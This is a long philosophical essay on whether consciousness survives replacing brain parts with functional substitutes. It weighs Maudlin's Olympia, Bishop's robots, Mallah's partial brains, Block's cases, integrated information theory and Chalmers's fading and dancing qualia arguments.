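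Maudlin then designs a simpler machine, Olympia. He arranges the troughs in the order in which the program will visit them. Where the program returns to a trough, he puts a second one further along and joins the two with a pipe. A mechanical arm travels down the row, filling or emptying each trough exactly as Klara would have done. The arm doesn't read the troughs and would make the same movements whatever they contained, so it isn't running the program.

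To make up for this, Maudlin places a copy of Klara at each trough, stopped in the state Klara would have reached by then, with a block of wood jamming its gears. A float in the trough sits at the expected water level. If the water is at the wrong level when the arm arrives, the float moves and pulls a chain, which stops the arm and frees that copy of Klara to take over. Olympia therefore does what Klara would do however the troughs are filled at the start, which means it runs Klara's program. In the toothache run, though, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still.

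Maudlin argues that the following three claims cannot all be true:

- Any machine that runs the right program through the right steps has the toothache.
- No machine has an experience unless it is carrying out a non-trivial computation.
- Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, during that period.

If running the program is enough for experience, Olympia has a toothache. The arm without the motionless copies computes nothing of interest, so it should not have one. But the physical activity is the same in both cases. Maudlin holds that the same physical activity must produce the same experience, and concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can be right.

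He rejects arguments that water troughs are the wrong sort of thing to feel pain, because he finds it just as hard to understand how neurons produce a toothache. His conclusion leaves open whether a silicon brain, or even a hydraulic one, could be conscious.

A computationalist might say that the copies do change Olympia's physical activity, because they change what would have happened. Maudlin answers that removing pins a pinball never touches doesn't change its path or the reasons for it, although a different first push would now send it somewhere else. He then imagines hanging a thin piece of metal, touching nothing, between the gears of each copy of Klara. The copy would jam if its block came out, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and on the computational theory the toothache has gone. In another version the chains slowly rust until they would snap if pulled, and Maudlin asks how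 the toothache could stop when they pass that point.

The rusting chains are less of a problem for computationalism than Maudlin suggests, because each chain covers a departure at only one trough. As the chains fail one after another, Olympia becomes a little less sensitive to departures each time, and a computationalist could say that the toothache fades gradually. A computationalist couldn't say this about the pieces of metal if someone fitted them all at once.

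Maudlin also applies the point to brains. Suppose a future scanner shows every neuron in someone's brain firing in exactly the same pattern on two occasions, but a synapse that neither pattern used was cut in between. Surely the person had the same experience both times. The computational theory leaves this open to doubt, because the cut changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances. This is his most persuasive case because it doesn't require readers to judge whether a clockwork machine could be conscious.

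*Conscious Computations* objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. This distinction suggests a possible reply to Maudlin, since if experience depends on the computations a machine actually performs, one could deny that Olympia's arm performs Klara's computations.

### Sam's pain

The philosopher Michael Antony published a similar argument in 1994 about an ordinary human brain. Bartlett describes Antony's case and tries to repair the argument in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*. In Antony's case, a man called Sam starts to feel pain when a region of his brain becomes active. A signal travels towards the region that plans actions, where it would lead him to look for aspirin. When the signal is halfway there, a device disables the planning region.

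Functionalists say that pain is, in part, a state disposed to cause plans for getting relief. The activity in Sam's pain region no longer has that disposition, so on this view it should no longer count as pain. But the device has only disabled an idle region. If losing one disposition isn't enough to end a pain, the device can disable as many idle regions as the functionalist thinks necessary.

A functionalist might reply that the disposition survives, just as a vase packed in bubble wrap is still fragile. Antony answers that by this standard almost anything could be pain, because the temperature of his coffee cup would also cause plans for getting relief if someone connected it to the right equipment.

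Bartlett thinks this shows that Sam's brain activity no longer plays the role of pain, but not that Sam is still in pain. Antony supports that second claim with the intuition that idle parts make no difference, which functionalists have a principled reason to reject. They distinguish a core realizer, here the activity in the pain region, from a total realizer, which also includes whatever gives that activity its role. On their view, the planning region was part of what realized the pain even while it was idle.

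To break the stalemate, Bartlett adds that Sam is grimacing:

1. Disabling the planning region cannot immediately stop the grimace, because that region plays no part in causing it.
2. Ending the pain very probably would stop the grimace immediately.
3. So disabling the planning region does not end the pain.

The second step relies on a principle about attention. Bartlett says that if someone is attending to an experience, any change in it will immediately change what they are disposed to think, feel or do. This is close to the principle behind Chalmers's dancing qualia argument, so Chalmers can hardly reject it.

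A functionalist could say that some other state keeps the grimace going once the pain has stopped. Bartlett calls this a very bold empirical bet, because the same thing would have to happen for every kind of experience and in nearly every such operation. But his own analogy makes the bet look safer. He compares the planning region to a car's wheels and the grimace to its brake lights, which stay on if someone removes the wheels. He also says that a car with immobilised wheels cannot be braking. So the lights stay on after the braking has ended because the pedal is still down. Similarly, the activity that used to be the core of Sam's pain is still there and still causes the grimace.

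Awkwardly, the functionalist has to accept that Sam, if asked at that moment, would say that it still hurt and would be wrong about a pain to which he was paying close attention. People do not make this kind of mistake about braking. Bartlett's argument is strongest here, but it is now about whether Sam could be so mistaken rather than about his idle planning region.

### Bishop's clockwork robot

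Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, removes the unused branches of a robot's program one at a time and asks, as Chalmers did about silicon chips, at what point the experience could fade. The first robot, R1, runs a program with the fine-grained organisation of a conscious system. It looks at a red square that never changes and repeatedly reports the colour. Bishop deletes each branch that this run does not take, until he reaches R2, a robot that moves through one fixed sequence of states.

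Each robot in the series differs from the one before only in lacking a branch it was never going to use. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting that branch could dim the robot's experience of red, so he concludes that if R1 sees red, R2 does too.

Bishop then argues that if going through the right sequence of states is enough for experience, far too many things would see red. Hilary Putnam had shown that any system which keeps entering new states can be matched to a fixed sequence. A car's milometer, for example, can be matched to the run of ones if a reading of 0 stands for 0 0 0, 1 for 1 0 0, 2 for 1 0 1, and every higher reading for 1 1 1. A milometer or a rock could then have the robot's experience, which Bishop takes as a refutation of functionalism.

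The talk abstract *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006) presents Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computation is defined with little or no reference to causes, then which computation a system performs depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. Stricter definitions, such as Chalmers's, avoid this problem by including what the system would have done in other circumstances, but Bishop's series is meant to show that what it would have done makes no difference to experience.

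Bishop reports Chalmers's objection that R1 is sensitive to its input and R2 is not. Bishop responds by imagining a fault in R1's camera system that leaves the image of a red square permanently in R1's memory. R1 would call everything red, but its program would run as before, and Bishop thinks it would still see red, like a person having a hallucination.

Chalmers replied on his website that Bishop's deletions gradually turn the robot into a "wind-up" system, and that this plausibly destroys its beliefs. The fading qualia argument concerns someone who keeps their beliefs and would have to be wrong about their experience, so it does not apply when the beliefs disappear too. In the case of the faulty camera, Chalmers cares about whether the processes inside the robot could have gone differently, and in R1 they still could. He thinks it most plausible that an ordinary human and a blind human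 are both conscious, and that a humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain states is not.

Chalmers is right about the camera, since being cut off from the world is different from having no internal alternatives. His claim about beliefs is harder to defend. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah restates Bishop's series using replacement parts that step through a fixed sequence whatever signals reach them, and raises two objections to Chalmers's reply.

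One objection is that the replay parts might replace only some areas of the brain and leave intact the areas responsible for beliefs about experience. If they replace only the visual cortex, the person still believes that they see bright red, like Searle's patient early in the operation. If the replay parts have dimmed the red, the person is mistaken in the way Chalmers found implausible in Joe's case. If they have not dimmed it, visual experience does not depend on whether the visual cortex could have responded differently.

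Mallah also objects that Chalmers's opponents can give him the same reply, that silicon chips gradually destroy beliefs too. Chalmers can answer that silicon chips respond just as the neurons did, whereas replay parts no longer respond to one another, and belief plausibly depends on such responses. But this answer assumes that belief depends on function, which a committed opponent will deny. The case of the visual cortex is a stronger objection to Chalmers, because it arises even if he is right about belief.

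### Mallah's partial brains

Mallah, a functionalist, wants a better answer to Bishop. He thinks the replay parts are a distraction because they make people wonder what the parts themselves contribute, so his version leaves them out. Someone removes a piece of the brain and sends the rest exactly the signals the missing piece would have sent, so the remaining neurons do what they would have done anyway. They keep removing pieces this way until none of the brain is left.

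Consciousness cannot stay the same as parts are removed, since by the end there is no brain. Mallah finds it implausible that consciousness would vanish suddenly, so he concludes that it becomes partial, meaning that some of it is missing but what remains need not be any fainter.

He illustrates this with mental arithmetic. A person adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and notices that there was nothing to carry. Suppose the part of the brain that adds the units is missing, but the rest of the brain receives the signals that part would have sent. This partial brain knows that 2 and 4 make 6 in the tens column and that there was nothing to carry, but it knows nothing about 3 and 5 making 8. It still thinks it has added two two-digit numbers, because every signal it receives indicates that the rest of the work went normally.

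If experience works the same way, a brain without its visual areas might believe it was seeing when it was not. Mallah infers that there is no single inner observer who would notice the loss. He also answers Bishop by arguing that, for a functionalist, a brain with more and more replay parts is equivalent to a brain with fewer and fewer parts, so its consciousness can gradually shrink to nothing.

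Mallah accepts that if a partial brain can be wrong about whether it is seeing, as this answer implies, Chalmers cannot treat Joe's mistakes as a reason to reject fading qualia. Opponents of functionalism can then say that only the living part of a half-silicon brain is conscious and that consciousness becomes more partial with every added chip. Chalmers described Joe as seeing a washed-out pink, but on this account Joe might see some things in full colour and others not at all.

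The arithmetic example is more convincing about knowledge than about experience. The fact that 3 and 5 make 8 was available only in the missing part, so the partial brain has clearly lost it. It is much less clear that a person would lose the experience of red if surgeons removed the visual cortex and supplied its signals to the rest of the brain. If the visual cortex only prepares signals for the parts of the brain where experience occurs, the person might still see red. Mallah has shown that consciousness must shrink somewhere in his series, but not that it shrinks when the visual cortex is removed.

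### Whether an unused capacity can matter

A functionalist can answer all these arguments by accepting that an unused capacity can be part of the basis of an experience. Chalmers leans this way in his reply to Bishop. He admits that it may be hard to see how mere sensitivity to other inputs could affect consciousness, but says it is hard to see how any physical property could. If a law of nature links experience to the physical world, the law might refer to what a system is disposed to do as well as what it is doing.

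Such a law implies no contradiction, and for some mental states we would expect it. Maudlin grants that being intelligent or understanding a language is plausibly a matter of what someone could do. He thinks a toothache is different, because it happens entirely while someone feels it. He adds that the computationalist has trouble even with intelligence when it is exercised. Olympia might solve a problem intelligently, then solve it again by the same movements with the pieces of metal hanging in the gears. The computationalist would have to say that the second solution was stupid.

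A functionalist can instead require only that the actual causes stay the same. Maudlin finds this much more plausible, so he directs his argument at computational theories rather than functionalism in general. Under this requirement, a plugged drain would make no difference to experience during the run of ones, because the pulses from A and C still open the valves and the full tank still sends a pulse to C. Replacing B with a part that fires on a timer could make a difference, because A and C would no longer cause B's states, even though the states would be the same as before.

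This distinction exposes a weakness in Bishop's series. Deleting an unused branch could leave a robot that jams if the input changes, in which case the signal from the red square is still one of the causes of what it does next. It could also leave a robot that carries on whatever the input, so that the signal no longer makes any difference. Bishop's robot is the second kind, because he replaces each branching transition with a linear one. He describes this as removing something the robot never uses, but it also cuts the connection between the signal and what the robot does next, which was in use.

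Requiring the same causes also explains what is wrong with another of Zuboff's cases. In "The Story of a Brain" (1981), the neurons of a single brain end up scattered across the universe, and a cartridge attached to each one stimulates it when its old neighbours would have. The neurons fire in the same pattern as before. Maudlin observes that none of these neurons plays any functional role, since none affects another.

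Chalmers cannot simply require that experience depend on actual causes, because he defines organisation by how each part would respond to different inputs. A chip could fire according to a script but also contain a working simulation of the neuron, which would take over if an unexpected signal arrived, making the chip a small version of Olympia. Because each chip would respond to any input as its neuron would, a brain made of these chips would have the same organisation as the original at the level of neurons. By Chalmers's principle, it would also have the same experiences. Yet as long as the script was right, no chip would fire because another one did. Anyone who thinks experience depends on actual causes must therefore either reject the principle at the level of neurons or describe the brain in enough detail to distinguish a script from a simulation.

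Actual causes are also hard to identify. Many neurons prevent others from firing, so a cell may fire because an inhibitory neighbour stayed quiet. The neighbour looks idle because removing it would change nothing during that minute, yet its silence helps to explain why the cell fired. Some functionalists look for a middle position. Kanai and Ma, for example, count an unused capacity only if it belongs to a part that is helping to produce the present state. The philosopher Colin Klein proposed another in 2008, meant to let experience depend on physical activity without implying that everything is conscious. Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's attempt fails.

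Whichever condition functionalists choose, they face a problem if surgeons install scripted chips only in the visual cortex. If the simulations are still available to take over, the region keeps its unused capacities but loses its normal causes. Without the simulations, it loses both. In either case, the person's thinking neurons work normally and the person reports a vivid red. Functionalists who say that the red has gone must accept that a rational person can be badly wrong about what they are seeing, while those who say that it remains must accept that, for that minute, it made no difference how the visual cortex produced its signals.

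## Which parts of a conscious system are non-conscious

Scripted chips in the visual cortex could take the red out of someone's experience only if the visual cortex was part of that experience to begin with. The same goes for Zuboff's gadget. In the simplest replacement case we start with a seemingly non-conscious part, and people who accept that description may be accepting any of three claims:

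- The part has no experience of its own.
- The part lies outside the physical basis of the whole system's experience, that is, the parts and activity that make the experience up.
- Replacing the part with something that sends out the same signals would leave the whole system's experience as it was.

A single neuron presumably has no experience of its own, but we can't infer from this whether replacing it would change the system's experience, let alone whether replacing every neuron would. The experience could still depend on the neurons, just as a novel's story depends on its pages even though no single page is a story.

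We can replace a part outside the physical basis of experience without changing the experience, as long as the substitute still supports the rest of the system. People with mechanical hearts, for example, can still see and hear. But this is unsurprising, and no number of such replacements would show what happens when surgeons replace the tissue that makes up the experience. And if "non-conscious" just means that replacing the part leaves experience unchanged, the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove.

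Much of the appeal of the simple case probably comes from confusing these claims. A reader agrees that the visual cortex has no experience of its own, and then accepts that surgeons can take it out as they would a heart. Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, confuses the claims in the other direction. He imagines replacing the brain region responsible for colour perception with a computer circuit, which he assumes is not conscious. He infers that the person might lose the experience of colour and identify a green object only by a kind of gut feeling. Since people can tell when they are relying on gut feeling, he thinks this person would behave differently, although the circuit was supposed to keep everything working as before. He takes this contradiction as evidence that experience has physical effects. But the neurons that the circuit replaced had no experience of their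 own either, so a circuit without experience might still help make up the person's experience. Brownstein mentions this possibility only in passing.

Chalmers does not need any of the three claims, because he starts by supposing that replacing neurons removes experience. But his opponents have to say which replacements remove it, so they need a view about which parts make up an experience.

### Subjects inside subjects

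On one view, whether a system is conscious depends partly on whether its parts have experiences of their own. When Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that pain is a functional state, he added a rule that nothing capable of feeling pain can divide into parts that each have the organisation needed for pain. He added it to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject. If he was right, a brain in which a tiny person replaced each neuron would feel nothing, even if the tiny people did the neurons' work perfectly.

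Block shows that the rule is hard to state. If it excludes only systems whose parts can all feel pain, it does not exclude his own robot with little men in its head, because the robot's mechanical body is also a part and feels nothing. If it excludes any system with even one part that can feel pain, it excludes pregnant women and anyone with a sentient parasite. A better version excludes a system only when parts that can feel pain play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

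Block's traveller, whose body comes to be made of tiny ships with conscious crews, is a counterexample to the claim that a system can't be conscious if conscious beings play a crucial role in its organisation. Without the crews, the traveller's carbon would stop behaving like carbon and his neurons would stop working. Yet Block thinks he could still feel pain.

The case also works in reverse. Suppose the crews install autopilots and go home. The ships no longer contain conscious beings, but everything built from them works as before, and it is hard to believe that the traveller's headache would stop. Giving a part experiences of its own, or taking them away, seems to make no difference to what the whole experiences.

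Many readers feel that the traveller is conscious and the robot is not, even though both depend on little people. Block suggests that this is because the little people play different roles. The ships' crews change only the traveller's microphysics, and no method of psychology or neurophysiology could detect them. The men in the robot's head do the work of its psychological machinery. Chalmers's homunculi fall between the two, since they replace the neurons but keep the relations between them, so Block's explanation doesn't settle whether the system they run is conscious.

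Block also considers what he would say if X-rays revealed thousands of trained fleas running his own head. He can't decide whether he would still know for certain that he had experiences. If he would, then at least one creature with fleas in its head would be conscious. He answers that, since he does have experiences, doubting that such creatures are conscious already involves doubting that he is one of them. The logic is sound, but it means that an X-ray showing fleas in his head would undermine his view.

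### What makes up an experience and what enables it

Claiming that a part lies outside the physical basis of experience depends on distinguishing what makes something up from what merely has to be there for it to exist. Block illustrates this distinction with a banana in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. Bananas could not exist without air and light, but they are not made of air and light in the way they are made of carbohydrate. Similarly, experience requires blood flow in the brain, but blood flow is probably not part of what experience is. Block thinks activity in the upper part of the brainstem, the structure that connects the brain with the spinal cord, is a much better candidate.

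Block also distinguishes the total neural basis of an experience, which is enough to produce it, from the core neural basis, which is the part of the total that makes it this experience rather than another. For the experience of a face, the core may be activity in the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe. When researchers showed a face to one eye and a house to the other, people saw the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. Activity in the patch rose when they saw the face and fell when they saw the house, although the images stayed the same. Nobody thinks the patch would produce the experience of a face if it were kept alive alone in a bottle. It needs a background, which Block thinks may consist of connections between the cortex, the upper brainstem and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

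Functionalists similarly distinguished the core realizer of Sam's pain from its total realizer. Under either distinction, a part can be outside the core and still belong to the basis. Replacing the heart with a mechanical one wouldn't change experience, but replacing the fusiform face area might change only the experience of faces, and replacing the background could change every experience.

It is much harder to find out where a given part belongs. Suppose that scientists could harmlessly switch off any group of neurons and ask the person what had changed. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, compares this procedure to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower until it falls. The standing tower is the experience, and the blocks are all the brain activity that goes with it. If the scientists stopped just before the tower fell, the remaining activity would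 be just enough for the experience. They still wouldn't know what the experience consists of, because some of the remaining activity may only support other activity, and some of what they removed may have been part of the experience but had a backup. Miller thinks that switching some neurons off while stimulating others might identify a few of the parts that make up an experience, but not all of them.

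In principle, replacing tissue is a better test than switching it off. A device that sends the right signals does the supporting work of the tissue it replaces, so if the experience still changed, the tissue was presumably part of the experience. Unfortunately, the person would give the same report whether or not the experience had changed.

A person's reports can fail to settle which parts of the brain are non-conscious. Block describes a brain-injured patient, G.K., who can identify a single object on either side of him but reports only the one on the right when there are two. When a face appears on the left and G.K. says he cannot see it, his fusiform face area responds almost as strongly as when he says he can. He may be experiencing the face without being able to report it. Alternatively, the face area may be only part of the core basis of the experience, or a background condition that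 the core needs may be missing. G.K. would say the same thing in all three cases. Block argues that the basis of experience does not include the machinery that lets people think about and report it, partly because he thinks people experience more than they can take in and report. On his view, replacing the visual areas carries a greater risk of changing experience than replacing the areas that produce the report.

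### Missing and damaged tissue

The cerebellum, at the back of the skull beneath the cortex, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In 2015, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without one. She had walked unsteadily for most of her life and came to hospital with dizziness and nausea, but she was conscious and could describe her symptoms. Her case shows that a person can have experience without a cerebellum, though losing one may have different effects, because a brain that grows without a cerebellum may develop differently.

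This complicates arguments about gradual replacement. If surgeons started with the cerebellum, they could replace about four fifths of a person's neurons before anyone had reason to expect a change in experience. Joe, who is supposed to be halfway to losing his experience, might then have perfectly ordinary experience. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument divides the brain into tenths, and eight of them could fall almost entirely within the cerebellum. Each of the other two would hold more neurons than half the cerebral cortex, which has about 16 billion. Chalmers worries that swapping half a brain might create a new person, and swapping half a cortex seems no safer. He can fix this by dividing only whatever makes up the experience into tenths, but then he needs at least a rough idea of what that is.

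Damage to the cortex is somewhat more informative than a missing cerebellum. People who lose part of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, go blind in the matching part of their visual field. Activity there may be part of seeing, or the area may only pass on signals that later areas need, like the optic nerve, which also causes blindness when cut.

In 1930 a surgeon removed much of both frontal lobes from a New York stockbroker. The man became boastful and easily distracted. Yet the neurologist Richard Brickner reported that the patient once toured a hospital with two eminent neurologists, who noticed nothing odd about him for more than an hour. Some researchers infer from such cases that the frontal lobes are not part of the basis of experience. Their opponents reply that these operations leave some frontal tissue behind, which may be enough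 to support experience.

Some children are born with almost no cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker has argued that they are conscious, and Block suggests that they may have the background of experience with few or none of the cores. If so, the cortex supplies most of what people experience but is not what makes them conscious. The children cannot say whether this is right, and the evidence from their behaviour is open to the same doubts as G.K.'s report.

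### A test of two theories

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) point out that theories of consciousness divide into sensory and cognitive ones, which disagree about which parts of a system are conscious. On a sensory theory, activity in the visual areas makes up the experience of seeing. On a cognitive theory, this activity becomes conscious only when other systems, such as those for reasoning and report, can use it. Zuboff's gadget therefore replaces the experience itself if a sensory theory is right. If a cognitive theory is right, the gadget may replace only the processing that provides information to those other systems, in which case his conclusion is true but not very surprising.

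In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of one theory of each kind, which supporters of both had helped design. Global workspace theory is cognitive and gives the prefrontal cortex a large role. Integrated information theory locates experience mainly at the back of the cortex. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while recording their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or implanted electrodes.

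Supporters of workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when each image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. Prefrontal activity also contained little information about some things that people plainly saw, such as which way a face was turned. Supporters of integrated information theory had correctly predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would respond for as long as the image lasted. They had also predicted that activity in these areas would stay synchronised throughout, but it did not.

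So each theory failed a test that its supporters had agreed in advance was important. The results give somewhat more support to the idea that lasting experience goes with lasting activity at the back of the brain. But they cannot show that this activity makes up the experience, because the study only recorded brain activity, and Miller's problem would remain even if scientists could switch off any neuron they chose.

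Mudrik and colleagues propose that experience requires both a sensory component and availability to other systems, and that these are not two separate kinds of consciousness. If they are right, a surgeon could end a visual experience by disrupting either one, so neither the visual cortex nor the systems that use its signals would be a safe place to start replacing parts.

### Replacement under integrated information theory

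Integrated information theory gives the most exact answer to which parts matter. Its supporters begin with features they think every experience has, such as unity and definite limits, and look for physical systems whose causal powers have matching features. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For any set of parts in its present state, one calculates how strongly the set constrains its own past and future states, and how much of this constraint would disappear if one divided the set where it is most weakly joined. That amount is the set's integrated information, φs. A set with more integrated information than any set it overlaps with is a complex. Only complexes have experiences, and no two complexes share a part. A second quantity, Φ, adds up the causal contributions of the groups of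 parts within a complex and the relations among them, and measures how much consciousness the complex has.

The ban on overlap has much the same effect as Putnam's rule. It implies that if the ships' crews have more integrated information in their brains than the traveller has in his, the crews are conscious and the traveller is not, although no neurologist could find anything wrong with him. Tononi and Koch (2015) accept a similar consequence when they deny that groups of individuals are conscious. Anyone who shares Block's judgement about the traveller has a reason to doubt the theory on this point.

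On this theory, the cerebellum is replaceable. Marshall and colleagues explain that its circuits work in separate modules, with signals running mostly one way, so it probably does not belong to the main complex. However, the theory implies that a silent neuron inside the complex contributes to experience as long as it could fire, and stops contributing if something disables it. Cutting an unused synapse could therefore change an experience without changing any cell's firing, which is what Maudlin found incredible.

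In its favour, integrated information theory explains why people can lose consciousness in a seizure, when huge numbers of neurons fire together but the brain has few different states available to it. It also led to a clinical measure that reliably separates conscious from unconscious patients. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and score the complexity of the electrical response. But the evidence for this measure comes only from brains, so the measure cannot show whether a computer with the same functions and a different causal structure would have experience. Functionalists can also use the measure without accepting the theory.

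*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a case where the whole system is replaced. It compares a system of four on-off units with a 117-unit computer that simulates it. The computer keeps the states of the four simulated units in registers and works out their next states from a stored table of the system's rules, taking eight steps for each step of the original. The simulated units go through the same sequence of states as the original units indefinitely.

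| | Original system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | No more than 6 in any complex |

The computer as a whole has a φs of zero, and grouping its components into larger units does not give it the original's causal structure. The researchers also replaced the four units with a system that follows different rules. The new system's causal structure differed substantially from the original's, but the computer's hardly changed when it simulated the new system, which it did just as faithfully. They conclude that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, perhaps even by simulating every neuron, without reproducing the person's experience.

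These calculations show what follows from the theory, but they are not evidence that it is true. They also leave room for some replacements inside the complex. Findlay and his colleagues tested a conventional computer, in which everything passes through a few central components. Marshall and colleagues say that neuromorphic hardware, which copies the parallel layout of a brain, might do better, and they plan to test this. Because Chalmers's chips keep the neurons' connections, his series could end with something closer to neuromorphic hardware than to the 117-unit machine. Under the theory, each chip would still have to be integrated in its own right to count as a single unit. A chip that looks up its output in a table might fail this requirement where one with a more tightly connected interior would pass, although for Chalmers the choice between them makes no difference.

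So under integrated information theory, even a perfect match between whole-system states is not enough to preserve experience. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, two systems can share every transition between such states and still differ in integrated information. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes two small coin-counting devices that do the same job and form complexes of three units with the same φs, but one has a much lower Φ than the other. The dial that replaced B and C in the three-component system also kept all sixteen transitions, so on this theory we would have to calculate the new system's integrated information before trusting the replacement.

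*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) describes a version of gradual replacement designed for integrated information theory. Tiny robots replace the neurons of Giulio Tononi, the theory's founder, without his knowledge. The robots act only as relays. Each one sends its neuron's incoming signals to a computer outside the head, which simulates the neuron and sends back its output. Once two connected neurons are both simulated, so is the connection between them, and the physical feedback loops that the theory requires for consciousness gradually disappear.

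Shanahan then supposes that someone tortures the simulated Tononi and afterwards restores his biological neurons, updated with everything that has happened. According to the theory, nobody felt any pain, but the restored Tononi remembers agony. Shanahan allows that Tononi might consistently call this memory false, so he imagines offering him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory wiped before the neurons are restored. Someone who really believed the theory ought to accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

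He is probably right about that, but it is weak evidence against the theory. Someone who thought the theory 95 per cent likely to be true could sensibly refuse 10,000 dollars for a one-in-twenty chance of being tortured. Shanahan's other objection is stronger. Tononi says that his own consciousness is the one thing he is certain of, and his simulated twin says the same for matching reasons. High Φ does not cause either of them to say it. Shanahan imagines a machine whose claim to be conscious would depend on its Φ, because it calculates the Φ of any system, including itself. A low-Φ copy of this machine would correctly announce that it was not conscious. People don't become certain that they are conscious by calculating Φ, so it is unclear why the theory should treat Tononi's claim as knowledge and his twin's as a mistake. A supporter can say that Tononi's experience itself justifies his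 claim, but the theory starts from what people claim to know about their experience, so it needs to explain how they know it. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) applies Chalmers's two arguments to a neural prosthesis, reaches a similar conclusion, and finds no way to avoid the problem without significant changes to the theory.

Kanai and Ma question the calculation instead. Findlay and his co-authors begin by treating the computer's hardware elements as its units, which Kanai and Ma think may be an outsider's choice. The system's own organisation might be clearer in combinations of elements. They also doubt the rule that a system can be conscious at only one grain. Without that rule, a simulation might have experience at the coarse grain of the simulated neurons, whether or not it has any at the grain of the transistors. Whether a simulated brain can be conscious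 then depends largely on the rule, and the main argument for it is that every experience has definite limits. But someone could agree that their own experience has limits and still wonder whether the same matter could belong to a second subject.

### Prostheses outside the head

Shanahan's relays also raise the question of whether the distant computer has become part of Tononi. Pruss (2018), in *A quick argument against some materialisms*, considers a similar case, in which a wireless device replaces one of his neurons and connects through his home router to a server that simulates the neuron. He does not think the server would become part of him. He assumes that any fairly simple part of a person can be replaced with a prosthesis that is not part of them, without affecting their mental functioning. If all his parts were replaced like this, he would still be thinking but would have no material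 parts, which a materialist cannot accept. He concludes that people do not consist entirely of a finite number of simple parts. He notes that this is compatible with some kinds of materialism, such as the view that a person is a pattern in fields that extend everywhere.

The argument requires the assumption to hold at every stage, including when servers have replaced all but one neuron. A materialist who grants that one neuron can be replaced without harm need not grant that the last one can. The stronger reply is that the servers do become parts. One of Pruss's readers compares a person to a program that keeps running while engineers replace the machines it runs on. Pruss answers that he has legs and programs do not. This is a reasonable point about what a person is, but the server could be part of the physical basis of his experience without being part of his body.

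Distance alone can hardly exclude Pruss's server from the physical basis of experience. Block imagines a clinic that removes people's brains for cleaning. At first the staff stretch the nerves between brain and body like rubber bands, and later they use radio links so that customers can walk about during the cleaning. Few people would deny that a brain on the clinic's shelf is still part of the physical basis of its owner's experience. Pruss's server differs from that brain because it is artificial, and perhaps also because it belongs to a company that simulates neurons for thousands of other customers. A functionalist has no reason to care about either difference, because the simulated neuron does what the old one did.

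Someone who accepts integrated information theory will exclude the server because of how conventional computers work inside, not because of where it is. Kanai and Ma would draw the boundary around whatever the original organisation depended on, which might include the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. Pruss's argument requires the server to do the work of a neuron while staying outside the person, and a theory of experience has to settle whether that is possible.

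## Whether experience could change without the subject noticing

If Pruss's server did take something away from his experience, he would still say that nothing had changed. So would any other patient whose new parts sent the right signals. Chalmers thinks that a conscious, rational person could hardly be so wrong about what they are experiencing, and both of his arguments depend on this claim.

### What the subject ought to notice

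The fading and dancing arguments need slightly different premises. Joe, who is halfway from brain to silicon, has dim experiences but believes they are vivid. To rule out this case, Chalmers must assume that, under the actual laws of nature, no conscious being whose reasoning works properly is wrong about nearly all of its own experience. The man with the switch in his head is right at every moment that he sees a bright colour, but wrong to think it is the colour he saw a moment ago. To rule out this case, Chalmers must assume that a rational person can notice a significant change in their experience if they are paying attention to it when it changes.

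A case can violate one premise without violating the other. Someone born with a brain like Joe's would have been wrong about their experience all their life, but would never have failed to notice a change in it.

Both premises allow for mistakes by people who are distracted or deluded, and for differences too small to detect. Noticing a change here means forming a new judgement, whether or not the person says anything. Chalmers argues that a subject whose parts have been replaced cannot form one, because the system still works the same way.

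Vacchablogga's blog post *fading qualia* notes that Chalmers thinks some judgements about an experience partly consist of that experience, as when someone attends to the look of a tomato and thinks "I am having this". A functional isomorph with a different experience would then have a different thought, and that thought would be true. So Chalmers would be assuming his conclusion if he said that organisation fixes every judgement about experience. He can still say that it fixes whether a person judges that their experience has changed, which is all he needs for the switch argument.

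The premise that a subject would notice a change in experience also has to exclude interruptions in consciousness. Chalmers found it absurd that replacing a single neuron might switch experience on and off. Mogensen points out that some researchers think ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If they are right, people never notice the gaps because they aren't conscious during them. The switch between red and blue avoids this problem because the man is conscious throughout.

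Chalmers presents the premise as something we have learned from familiar cases, but Vacchablogga doubts that anyone has. Our main evidence of what other people experience is what they tell us, so we cannot use it to check whether their reports are accurate. Checking our own judgements against our own experience is nearly as circular, because the check is another judgement of the same kind. There is a little independent evidence, since people rarely contradict themselves about what they felt a minute ago and rarely scream and wince while denying that anything hurts.

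Humans may judge their experiences very well, but all of them are made of living tissue. Their record fits Chalmers's premise and a narrower one equally well, that no rational being made of the same material as humans is badly wrong about its experience. A critic who thinks the material matters will accept only the narrower premise, which Joe does not violate. Chalmers's premise is simpler, but as Vacchablogga says, anyone who appeals to simplicity could do so to argue directly for functionalism, without using Joe's case.

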